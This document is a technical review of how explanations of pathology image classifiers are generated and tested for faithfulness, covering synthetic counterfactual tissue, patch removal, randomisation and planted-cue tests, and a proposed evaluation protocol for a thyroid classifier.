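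These percentages don't measure how important a feature is. The classifier represents a slide by a weighted average of its tile vectors, and the software edits the tiles with the largest weights first. If 1% of the tiles have half of the total weight, editing them changes half of the average. A small percentage can therefore reflect concentrated attention, a sensitive classifier or a strong edit.

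### What six pathologists judged, and what they could not

Six pathologists reviewed 30 edited cases without knowing which method had produced each image. Two of them assessed each case. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image the most plausible, and in 58 they judged that it fitted the target class better than the unedited original.

Both comparisons were fairly easy for SCALE to win. In the first, the competing images came from two simpler variants of SCALE. One changed a single entry of the sparse vector, which often damaged the image, and the other edited windows independently, which left seams. In the second, the original image belonged to the opposite class, so even a modest change in the right direction would make the edited image a better fit.

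Qin and colleagues regard an explanation as trustworthy evidence about a model when it is realistic and its target features are recognisable. But these properties concern how plausible the explanation looks, not how faithfully it reflects the model.

The classifier's new prediction is not an independent test of which visible structure mattered, because SCALE uses UNI2-h at every stage. The concepts come from UNI2-h vectors, the diffusion model generates tiles from these vectors, and the classifier takes them as input. If the diffusion model works well, the generated tile has almost the same vector as the one the software requested. The classifier then responds to a vector that the software had already moved towards the target class. A successful result shows that the edit was preserved when the vector was turned into an image and encoded again.

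The classifier uses UNI2-h vectors, so it is reasonable to look there for what affects it. But the concepts, images and score all depend on the same extractor, so any blind spot in UNI2-h affects all three. Scoring the generated tiles with a classifier built on another extractor would show whether the new tissue looks like the target class outside UNI2-h. Comparing the chosen concept with unrelated concepts that move the vectors equally far could show what the original classifier uses.

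The choice of concept needs such a comparison because it depends on the slides' labels and the classifier's attention, not on how strongly each concept affects the prediction. A concept that merely accompanies the label can therefore be chosen. The concept's prototype contains everything the ten tiles have in common, possibly including their staining, and the selection rule allows all ten to come from one hospital. Staining is a less likely explanation, however, because the researchers tried colour normalisation and saw no meaningful change in their results.

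### Doing without a generator

*SCALE* contrasts its approach with HIPPO, a method from *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) that edits slides without generating synthetic tissue. HIPPO removes or adds patches of real tissue and records how the prediction changes. When the researchers applied it to classifiers for breast cancer metastases, they found that some could overlook small tumours and that non-tumour tissue could mislead them. They also found that attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

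That last finding is a reason for caution about any method that uses attention to choose where to edit. In SCALE's nine directions, however, editing high-attention tiles changed the prediction at least as much as editing random ones. HIPPO can show that a patch affects the prediction, but not whether its nuclei, stroma or colour is responsible.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generators more generally, on the grounds that a generator explains one black box with another. When an edited image changes the prediction, it is hard to tell whether the edit shows where the classifier's boundary lies or what the generator tends to draw.

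Their method changes pixels directly. To explain why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan, the software looks for the most similar scan in which the classifier did find one. For that scan, it has already worked out a minimal set of pixels that still produces the tumour prediction when the rest are replaced with a fixed value, typically black. It then takes a small rectangle in the original scan and changes the brightness of the pixels inside it step by step towards the values in that set. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

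Kelly and colleagues compared this with MoPaDi and a GAN-based method on 560 brain images and 277 images of skin lesions. Their best variant changed the prediction for 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images while staying close to the originals. The GAN's edited images resembled one another much more than the originals did, which suggests it had learned one standard transformation. MoPaDi's edits usually succeeded but changed far more of the image.

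This comparison supports the warning about generators, but it has limits. The researchers trained both competing methods with default settings on small datasets. MoPaDi normally edits images towards the boundary of a classifier built on its own encoder. Here the classifiers already existed, and the paper doesn't explain how the team connected MoPaDi to them. On the skin images, the generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed.

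Kelly and colleagues did not test this approach on slides, where it could have serious drawbacks. The software transfers pixel values without their arrangement, so it could make a patch darker or pinker but couldn't draw a papilla or close a gland. It would probably reveal a classifier's sensitivity to colour better than its use of tissue architecture. The resulting images might also look unlike any real tissue seen under a microscope.

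Kelly and colleagues accept this, arguing that an audit should reveal what changes the prediction even when the change makes no clinical sense. Such a change does reveal something real about the classifier, but a classifier may respond to an odd rectangle in ways that have little to do with its behaviour on normal slides. The StylEx researchers make a related point about adversarial examples, which are tiny alterations that fool a classifier but people usually can't interpret. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since small unnatural edits are good for finding weaknesses, while realistic ones are better for studying how the classifier treats real tumours.

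### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in how much of the classifier they involve and in which classifiers they can explain.

| Method | What the generator learns from | Edits real images? | Local or global | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN pairs | Slides and class labels | No | Global | May show differences the classifier ignores |
| StylEx | Images and the classifier's output | Yes, after reconstruction | Both | Needs a new generator for each classifier; untested by its developers on slides |
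| HistoXGAN | Unlabelled tiles and a feature extractor | No, redraws them | Local; global across many sequences | Loses some features and draws rare tissue poorly |
| MoPaDi | Unlabelled tiles | Yes | Local | Explains a classifier built on its own encoder |
| DiffExplainer | Unlabelled scans | Yes | Local | Depends on a student that imitates the classifier |
| SCALE | Tiles and UNI2-h features | Yes | Local, with concepts chosen for a whole class | Uses one extractor at every stage |
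| HIPPO | No generator | Yes, adds or removes patches | Local | Doesn't show which feature of a patch matters |
| Method of Kelly and colleagues | No generator | Yes | Local | May produce unrealistic images; can't draw new structures |

HistoXGAN can follow the gradient of an existing image classifier without retraining either network, so it could be a first way to check whether the lung classifier of Dolezal and colleagues uses the orange tint. If the tint appeared in the resulting image sequences, the next step would be to recolour real tiles without changing their structure.

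## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

Recolouring a real tile could prove an explanation wrong, and researchers have devised several other tests. Some check whether the explanation depends on the classifier at all. Others change or measure a single feature and record how the classifier's output responds. Nobody seems to have run all these tests on pairs of synthetic tissue images.

### Replacing the classifier with a random one

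An explanation of a classifier should change if someone destroys what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down until every layer was random. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, which left it only able to guess on new images. A saliency map that stays much the same in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

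Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training.

After randomisation, the signs of the integrated gradients values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the maps still looked similar, and the shape of a photographed bird remained visible. The nuclear membranes and follicle outlines highlighted in the thyroid maps of Dolezal and colleagues are also edges that a random network might mark, so the pathologists may have recognised the tissue's own structure in the maps. Drawing the same maps for a randomised thyroid classifier would show how much of the pattern depends on training.

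The outcome of these tests also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains more than one object and only one of them determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. A method's results on photographs are therefore a poor guide to its results on stained tissue. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects.

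With cGAN pairs, researchers first have to decide which part of the explanation should change. The share of concordant seeds and the list of selected seeds will almost certainly change, but the themes that pathologists report may not, because a random classifier selects from the same generator's pairs. If papillae appear only in the *BRAF*-like image in 40% of all pairs, the same will be true of roughly 40% of a random selection. Pathologists could then describe much the same differences for a classifier that has learned nothing. That would be evidence against the claim that the themes explain the classifier, but they could still describe the two classes.

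This test needs more than one random network, because even an untrained network responds to colour and brightness. If *BRAF*-like images are usually pinker, one random network may happen to score pink tiles low and match most of the labels, while another scores them high and reverses most of the pairs. Ten or twenty random networks would show how much agreement can arise by chance.

The closest published experiment compared differently designed thyroid classifiers, but it didn't test whether the selection depends on learning, because all of those networks had learned from the true labels. Randomisation would be a stricter test for the classifier-steered edits of Žigutytė and colleagues and Qin and colleagues, because it should change the images themselves as well as which ones are selected.

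### Planting a cue that only one classifier uses

An explanation can depend on the classifier and still point to the wrong feature. To test for this, researchers need classifiers that they know rely on a particular feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, produced such classifiers by adding artefacts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) to radiographs of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted the tag onto all hand radiographs of children before puberty, so that a network could recognise this age group by the tag alone.

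They then verified that the network had taken the bait. They collected images without the artefact that the network did not assign to the marked class j, added the artefact and counted how many predictions changed to j. With f for the network's predicted class, the resulting spurious score is

$$SC_j = P\big(f(x \text{ with artefact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag changes 180 of 200 predictions to the marked class, the score is 0.9. The researchers accepted a network as relying on the artefact if it scored above 0.85, and as a normal comparison if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

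An explanation can fail here by missing the artefact in the network that uses it or by pointing to the artefact in the network that doesn't. When the researchers knew which artefact to look for, saliency maps and concept activation vectors revealed the tag and the stripes but worked less well for the blur. Saliency maps also gave false positives for normal networks. When the artefact was unknown and absent from the images under study, none of the methods reliably separated the two kinds of network.

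Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had received no warning about artefacts couldn't detect the faulty classifiers with any of the explanations. For participants who had been warned, only concept activation vectors helped, and only when the artefacts were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether an explanation contains information about an unknown artefact, even if people fail to notice it. The result with human participants is more relevant here because pathologists judge synthetic tissue by eye.

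A version for the thyroid model could use blur. The team would train one classifier with all *BRAF*-like training slides slightly blurred. For a second classifier, it would blur tiles of both classes at random, so that blur no longer predicts the label. The team would use spurious scores to confirm that only the first classifier relies on blur. One cGAN, trained on the slides with the planted difference, would supply image pairs for both. The usual training routine already blurs some tiles, so the team should switch that off for the first classifier. A tint would be a worse choice of artefact, because stain normalisation might remove it before the tile reached the classifier.

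The cGAN method will probably fail this test, because the generator produces blurrier *BRAF*-like tiles whichever classifier selects the pairs. The method would pass only if pathologists reported blur clearly more often for the classifier that uses it. If they reported blur equally often for both, they would wrongly suggest that the other classifier uses it too. They could also report papillae for both and overlook the blur, in which case they would fail to detect that one classifier relies on it.

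No one seems to have published a test of this kind for synthetic tissue. The earlier experiment with artificially coloured breast slides from a single hospital tested what networks learn, not whether an explanation reveals it. Even passing such a test would be limited evidence, because an artefact in every slide of one class is much easier to find than a difference between a few hospitals.

### Changing one feature and checking the change

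If pathologists think that enlarged nuclei explain a prediction, the direct test is to enlarge the nuclei, leave everything else unchanged and run the classifier again. The explanation is doubtful if the prediction doesn't change, and incomplete if an edit that nobody suggested changes it just as much. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) presents a generator for such edits in breast tissue. MoPaDi edits an image towards a target prediction, which may change several features. CPathOGen instead makes a requested change and uses the classifier only after the image is finished.

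The generator is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general-purpose image model, that the researchers adapted using about 1.4 million tiles from 1,114 TCGA breast cancer slides. A cell detector, CellViT++, outlined the nuclei in each tile and assigned them to types. The software converted its output into two sets of controls:

- **A cell map** with five channels, which shows where the tumour, inflammatory, epithelial, stromal and necrotic cells are.
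- **A list of 16 numbers** for the whole tile, which describes the size, perimeter, elongation, dents and texture of the nuclei, and the colours.

The cell map enters the diffusion model alongside the noisy image. The 16 numbers act at every block of the network, which converts them into a scale γ and a shift β for its features h:

$$h' = (1+\gamma)\,h + \beta$$

To make a pair, the user changes one control and keeps the other controls and the starting noise the same.

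A generator may not produce what its inputs specify, so Singhal and Rai measured the generated tiles with three cell detectors. They had already used one of these, CellViT++, to label the training data and also used it to choose the best of eight candidate images for each request, so the other two, HoVer-Net and StarDist, are more independent checks. As a control, they compared each cell map with a real tile from another patient.

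| Check on 1,000 requests | CellViT++ | HoVer-Net | StarDist | Unrelated real tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and detected number of cells (correlation) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| The same for each cell type (average correlation) | 0.61 | 0.53 | not available | −0.02 |
| Cells found within 12.5 μm of the requested place (F1) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Feature follows five settings of its control (rank correlation) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | not available |

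F1 combines the share of requested cells that the detector found with the share of detected cells that were requested. A perfect score is 1. StarDist has the highest value partly because it doesn't identify cell types, so only the position has to match. The generator follows the total number of cells well but the individual types much less closely, partly because necrotic cells are rare and the detectors define the types differently.

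The rank correlation in the last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures whether the feature increases in the right order, not by the right amount. The reported checks also don't measure whether other features stay the same. If enlarging the nuclei also darkened them, the correlation for nuclear size could still be perfect. Comparing every control with every feature measured by the three detectors could reveal such side effects. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties outside the controls may change.

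They measure a classifier's response in two ways. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

$$d = \frac12\sum_k \lvert p'_k - p_k\rvert$$

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the edit. The flip rate is how often the most probable class changes. Suppose a tile's probabilities for four classes go from 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. The distance is only 0.05, but the prediction flips. A change from 0.90 to 0.60 for the leading class gives a distance of at least 0.30 without a flip, so the two measures can disagree.

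Singhal and Rai applied both measures to predictions of PAM50 subtypes, which divide breast cancers by gene expression. They trained simple classifiers on features from three existing networks. ResNet-50 is a general image network, while CTransPath and UNI2-h specialise in tissue.

| Edit | UNI2-h, mean distance | UNI2-h, flips | CTransPath, flips | ResNet-50, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain brightness | 0.246 | 35.1% | 36.7% | 38.6% |
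| Rotation of the tile | 0.109 | 15.4% | 14.8% | 28.7% |
| Larger or smaller nuclei | 0.260 | 36.3% | 31.6% | 36.4% |
| Nuclear shape | 0.232 | 34.4% | 30.7% | 40.4% |
| Number of immune cells | 0.257 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Mixing of immune and tumour cells | 0.158 | 24.3% | 20.0% | 24.8% |

With UNI2-h, the strongest of the three at this task, changing the stain brightness alone flipped 35% of the predictions, almost as many as changing the size of the nuclei. These predictions are for single tiles, which means that far fewer diagnoses for whole patients would change. The researchers also tested survival models, where each edit replaced one of a patient's 16 tiles and no edit flipped more than 1.3% of the predictions.

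Rotation is a useful baseline because the orientation of tissue on a slide is arbitrary. It still flipped 15% of the UNI2-h predictions, which means many tiles must be so close to the boundary between two subtypes that almost any disturbance changes the prediction. The other flip rates should therefore be compared with 15% rather than with zero.

Singhal and Rai divide the average distance for the four biological edits by the average for brightness and rotation. The ratio is 1.28 for UNI2-h and above 1 for every model they tested, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to biology than to nuisance factors. But the ratios are above 1 because rotation had a small effect. Dividing by the distance for brightness alone gives 0.92 for UNI2-h, 0.79 for CTransPath and 0.92 for ResNet-50, so for subtype prediction, brightness had a larger effect than the average biological edit with all three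 networks. The ratio also depends on how large the researchers made each edit, and brightness and the position of immune cells have no common unit.

The synthetic tiles are a further source of doubt. Singhal and Rai used 10,000 images per set and kept the reference tiles separate from those that supplied the controls. The synthetic tiles had an FID of 36.7, compared with 16.4 between two sets of real tiles. They therefore still differ measurably from real tissue, and an unnatural detail may cause some of the flips. These values can't be compared with the 3.67 to 7.35 of the four cGANs, because even real tiles scored 16.4 here. The researchers leave validation by experts and on slides from another source to future work.

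CPathOGen can only edit what its controls describe. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) instead takes the features to edit from a network's own vectors. A sparse autoencoder represents each tile with 30 active concepts out of roughly 10,000, which preserves over 80% of the variance in the vectors. The software raises or lowers one concept and passes the altered vector to the classifier, while a diffusion model draws the corresponding tissue for pathologists to name. The software can also switch off concepts for artefacts such as folds in the tissue. This method covers features that no cell detector measures, but the check on each edit is weaker, because a pathologist who recognises more lymphocytes in the images can't be sure that the concept contains nothing else.

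### Going back to real tissue

Researchers can test an explanation on real tiles by measuring the feature named in the explanation and checking whether the classifier's output varies with it. This avoids a problem with edited synthetic tiles, which always leave some doubt about whether the classifier responded to the feature or to a flaw in the image.

Researchers need to measure the correlation between a feature and the classifier's score separately within each class. Suppose that *BRAF*-like tiles have clearer nuclei and a pinker tint than *RAS*-like ones, and that the classifier uses only the tint. Across all tiles, nuclear clearing will correlate strongly with the score because both differ between the classes. Among *BRAF*-like tiles alone, the correlation should disappear, unless the tiles with clearer nuclei are also pinker.

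Comparing tiles from the same slide deals with much of that last problem, because they share a patient, a hospital, a staining batch and a scanner. For each of n tumours, the researchers would take the average score of the tiles with the most clearing and subtract the average score of those with the least:

$$\bar D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar s_{i,\text{high}}-\bar s_{i,\text{low}}\big)$$

A value close to zero counts against the explanation. A clear difference supports it but doesn't prove it, since other features, such as papillae, may be more common in the same parts of the slide as clear nuclei. In the closest precedent, HistoXGAN's developers compared the features that pathologists had named with annotations of real slides.

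HIPPO edits slides using only real patches. It works for classifiers that treat a slide as an unordered set of patches, because a slide with some patches missing is still a valid input to them. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* explains that removing a region tests whether it is necessary for a prediction, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Users can choose the patches from a pathologist's outlines or by attention score, or let the software search for those that contribute most to the prediction.

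Its developers used pathologists' tumour outlines to test classifiers for breast cancer metastases built on six feature extractors. The average balanced accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Some of the classifiers relied heavily on tissue outside the tumour, which was not apparent from the accuracy figures. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* applies the same approach to a risk score based on genes active in tumour cells. The researchers removed all tumour patches from slides with a high predicted risk, and in a second experiment kept only those patches. If the predicted risk stayed high without the tumour, the classifier would be relying on other tissue.

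For the classifiers of Dolezal and colleagues, which average the scores of all tiles, HIPPO would add little. If a slide has N tiles with an average score of s̄, removing k tiles with an average of s̄ₖ gives

$$\bar s' = \frac{N\bar s - k\bar s_k}{N-k}$$

Suppose a thyroid slide has 1,000 tiles with an average score of −0.60, and the 100 tiles with papillae average −0.90. If the slide's score is the average of its tile scores, removing those 100 tiles changes it to −0.57. This change adds nothing to the fact that tiles with papillae score lower than the rest, and it can't show whether the papillae or the nuclei inside them are responsible. In an attention-based classifier, removing tiles also changes the weights of the remaining ones, so the test can reveal something that the individual scores don't.

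### Recovering known morphology

When pathologists already know what distinguishes two classes, researchers can check whether an explanation contains the known features. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into a benchmark, MorphoRecoveryBench. It covers seven classification tasks in six organs, including the lung task that Dolezal and colleagues used as a trial run. For 11 of the classes, a pathologist reviewed a short reference description based on the literature.

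The researchers used the benchmark to test SCOPE, their method for explaining slide classifiers in words. SCOPE starts from the vector that an attention-based classifier computes for a whole slide. It approximates this vector as a sum of about 25 concepts from a bank of 989, such as "signet ring cell", which the researchers extracted from the captions of educational pathology videos. Because the classifier's last step is linear, its raw score ℓ for a class splits exactly into

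$$\ell = \sum_k u_k\,(c_k\cdot w) + \rho + b$$

where u_k is the amount of concept k in the slide, c_k the concept's vector, w the classifier's weights and b a constant. The residual ρ is whatever the concepts don't capture. A language model then summarises the concepts with the largest contributions in one to three sentences.

Another language model compares this summary with the reference description, and the score is again an F1. If three of a summary's six claims are correct and they cover three of the five reference features, the F1 is 0.55. SCOPE averaged 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen concepts. An older approach that scores every concept by its similarity to each tile reached 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from random. The automatic scores correlated well (0.87) with those of a pathologist who reviewed 47 explanations.

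A good result on this benchmark is mainly evidence of plausibility. A program given only the class name could copy features from a textbook and score nearly perfectly, even for a classifier with random weights. A faithful explanation of a lung classifier that relied only on a hospital's staining would score zero. The benchmark's random baseline doesn't address this problem, because it replaces the concepts in the explanation, not the classifier. Running SCOPE on classifiers trained with shuffled labels would be more informative, since its score should then fall to about 0.09.

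The benchmark has some bearing on faithfulness. Lazard and colleagues chose tasks on which classifiers do well and the known features largely define the class, so we can reasonably expect the classifiers to use some of those features. But a low score is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the explanations are wrong or that the classifier uses other features. When the team built SCOPE on three networks, all three classified well, with an AUROC above 0.86, but the explanations scored 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. Lazard and colleagues favour the view that the lower-scoring explanations were wrong, and blame how the networks represent concepts.

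Removing the residual provides more direct evidence. When the researchers classified slides from the concepts alone, the AUROC fell by only about two points on average, so the concepts retain most of what the classifier needs. The concepts could still be misnamed, since shuffling their names would leave the AUROC unchanged. Misnaming is a practical concern because the network's vectors for "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", an abnormal skin cell, are nearly identical.

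SCOPE's description of HPV-positive head and neck cancer includes tightly packed cells with little cytoplasm and many lymphocytes. In Dolezal and colleagues' study, pathologists had seen similar features in synthetic images from a generator trained on another hospital's slides. The agreement suggests that these features accompany HPV in both sets of slides, but either classifier might rely on something else. The description also compares the tissue to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and mentions a scaly crust, which seems out of place in the throat.

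Nobody appears to have scored pathologists' descriptions of cGAN pairs on the benchmark. The review of the synthetic lung images was an informal test of the same kind, and its success has the same limitation.

### What researchers should report

Any of these tests can mislead if a study reports only the most convincing images. The study should therefore give the outcome for every seed, including the reversed pairs, alongside the concordance expected by chance. It should also report how many pairs showed each feature and how many showed the opposite difference.

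At least two pathologists, preferably from outside the team, should review the same pairs without labels, so that the study can report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each pathologist answered at random but said yes as often as they actually did. Suppose two pathologists each report papillae in 80 of 100 pairs and agree on 80 pairs. They would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is only 0.38.

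A study should also train several generators on the same slides, starting from different random weights. If only one produces darker colloid in the *BRAF*-like images, that difference probably comes from the generator's training rather than the tumours. Dolezal and colleagues describe a single cGAN for each type of tumour.

### A protocol for the thyroid classifier

The thyroid classifier is a good candidate for a full test because its generator is public and pathologists named specific features. The sample sizes and thresholds below are suggestions, not published standards.

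1. **State the claims.** The team writes down which features it will test, such as clearer nuclei, papillae and darker colloid, and adds two technical ones, tint and blur. It also decides in advance what size of effect would matter.
2. **Generate the pairs.** The team trains two more cGANs on the same slides, classifies 1,000 seeds from each of the three and reports all outcomes.
3. **Describe them blind.** Three thyroid pathologists from outside the team review 200 randomly chosen concordant pairs, without labels and exactly as the classifier receives them. They review another 200 from the non-concordant seeds. The team sets aside any feature with a kappa below 0.6.
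4. **Randomise.** The team trains 20 classifiers on shuffled labels and mixes 200 of the pairs they select into the same review. With 200 pairs in each group, the comparison can reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often a feature appears.
5. **Plant a cue.** The team repeats the review with the two blur classifiers. If the pathologists can't tell them apart, the pairs can still suggest features to test, but only the remaining steps can show which of them the classifier uses.
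6. **Edit single features.** Recolouring and blurring real tiles requires no generator. Editing nuclei requires a thyroid version of CPathOGen, and papillae and colloid would need new controls. The team uses an edited tile only if two independent detectors confirm that the intended feature changed and the others barely did.
7. **Return to real slides.** The team compares tiles within each of the 134 external tumours. If the difference in score varies between tumours with a standard deviation of 0.3, this number is enough to detect an average difference of about 0.07. Counting thousands of tiles as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is.

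The invented results below show how the team could combine the evidence. Negative numbers mean the score moved towards *BRAF*-like. Each edit is as large as the average difference in the pairs.

| Feature | Share of pairs, real / shuffled classifiers | Change in score when edited alone | Difference within real slides | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer nuclei | 62% / 40% | −0.45 | −0.20 | The classifier uses them |
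| Papillae | 45% / 43% | no control yet | −0.15 | Undecided |
| Pinker tint | 55% / 38% | −0.03 | too little variation | Hardly used, though common in the pairs |
| Darker colloid | 35% / 34% | no control yet | −0.01 | No sign that the classifier uses it |
| Blur | 3% / 3% | −0.30 | −0.25 | Used, though the pathologists rarely noticed it |

In this example, the tint passes the randomisation test because it often appears with clearer nuclei, and only editing the tint shows that it hardly affects the score. The team would have missed blur if it had tested only the features the pathologists reported. If the score differs by 1.3 on average between the two images in a pair, the edits to nuclei, tint and blur add up to 0.78, or 60% of that difference. Some of the remainder may come from combinations of features, which the team can check by editing two at once. The rest may come from papillae, so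 the next step would be to build a control for them.
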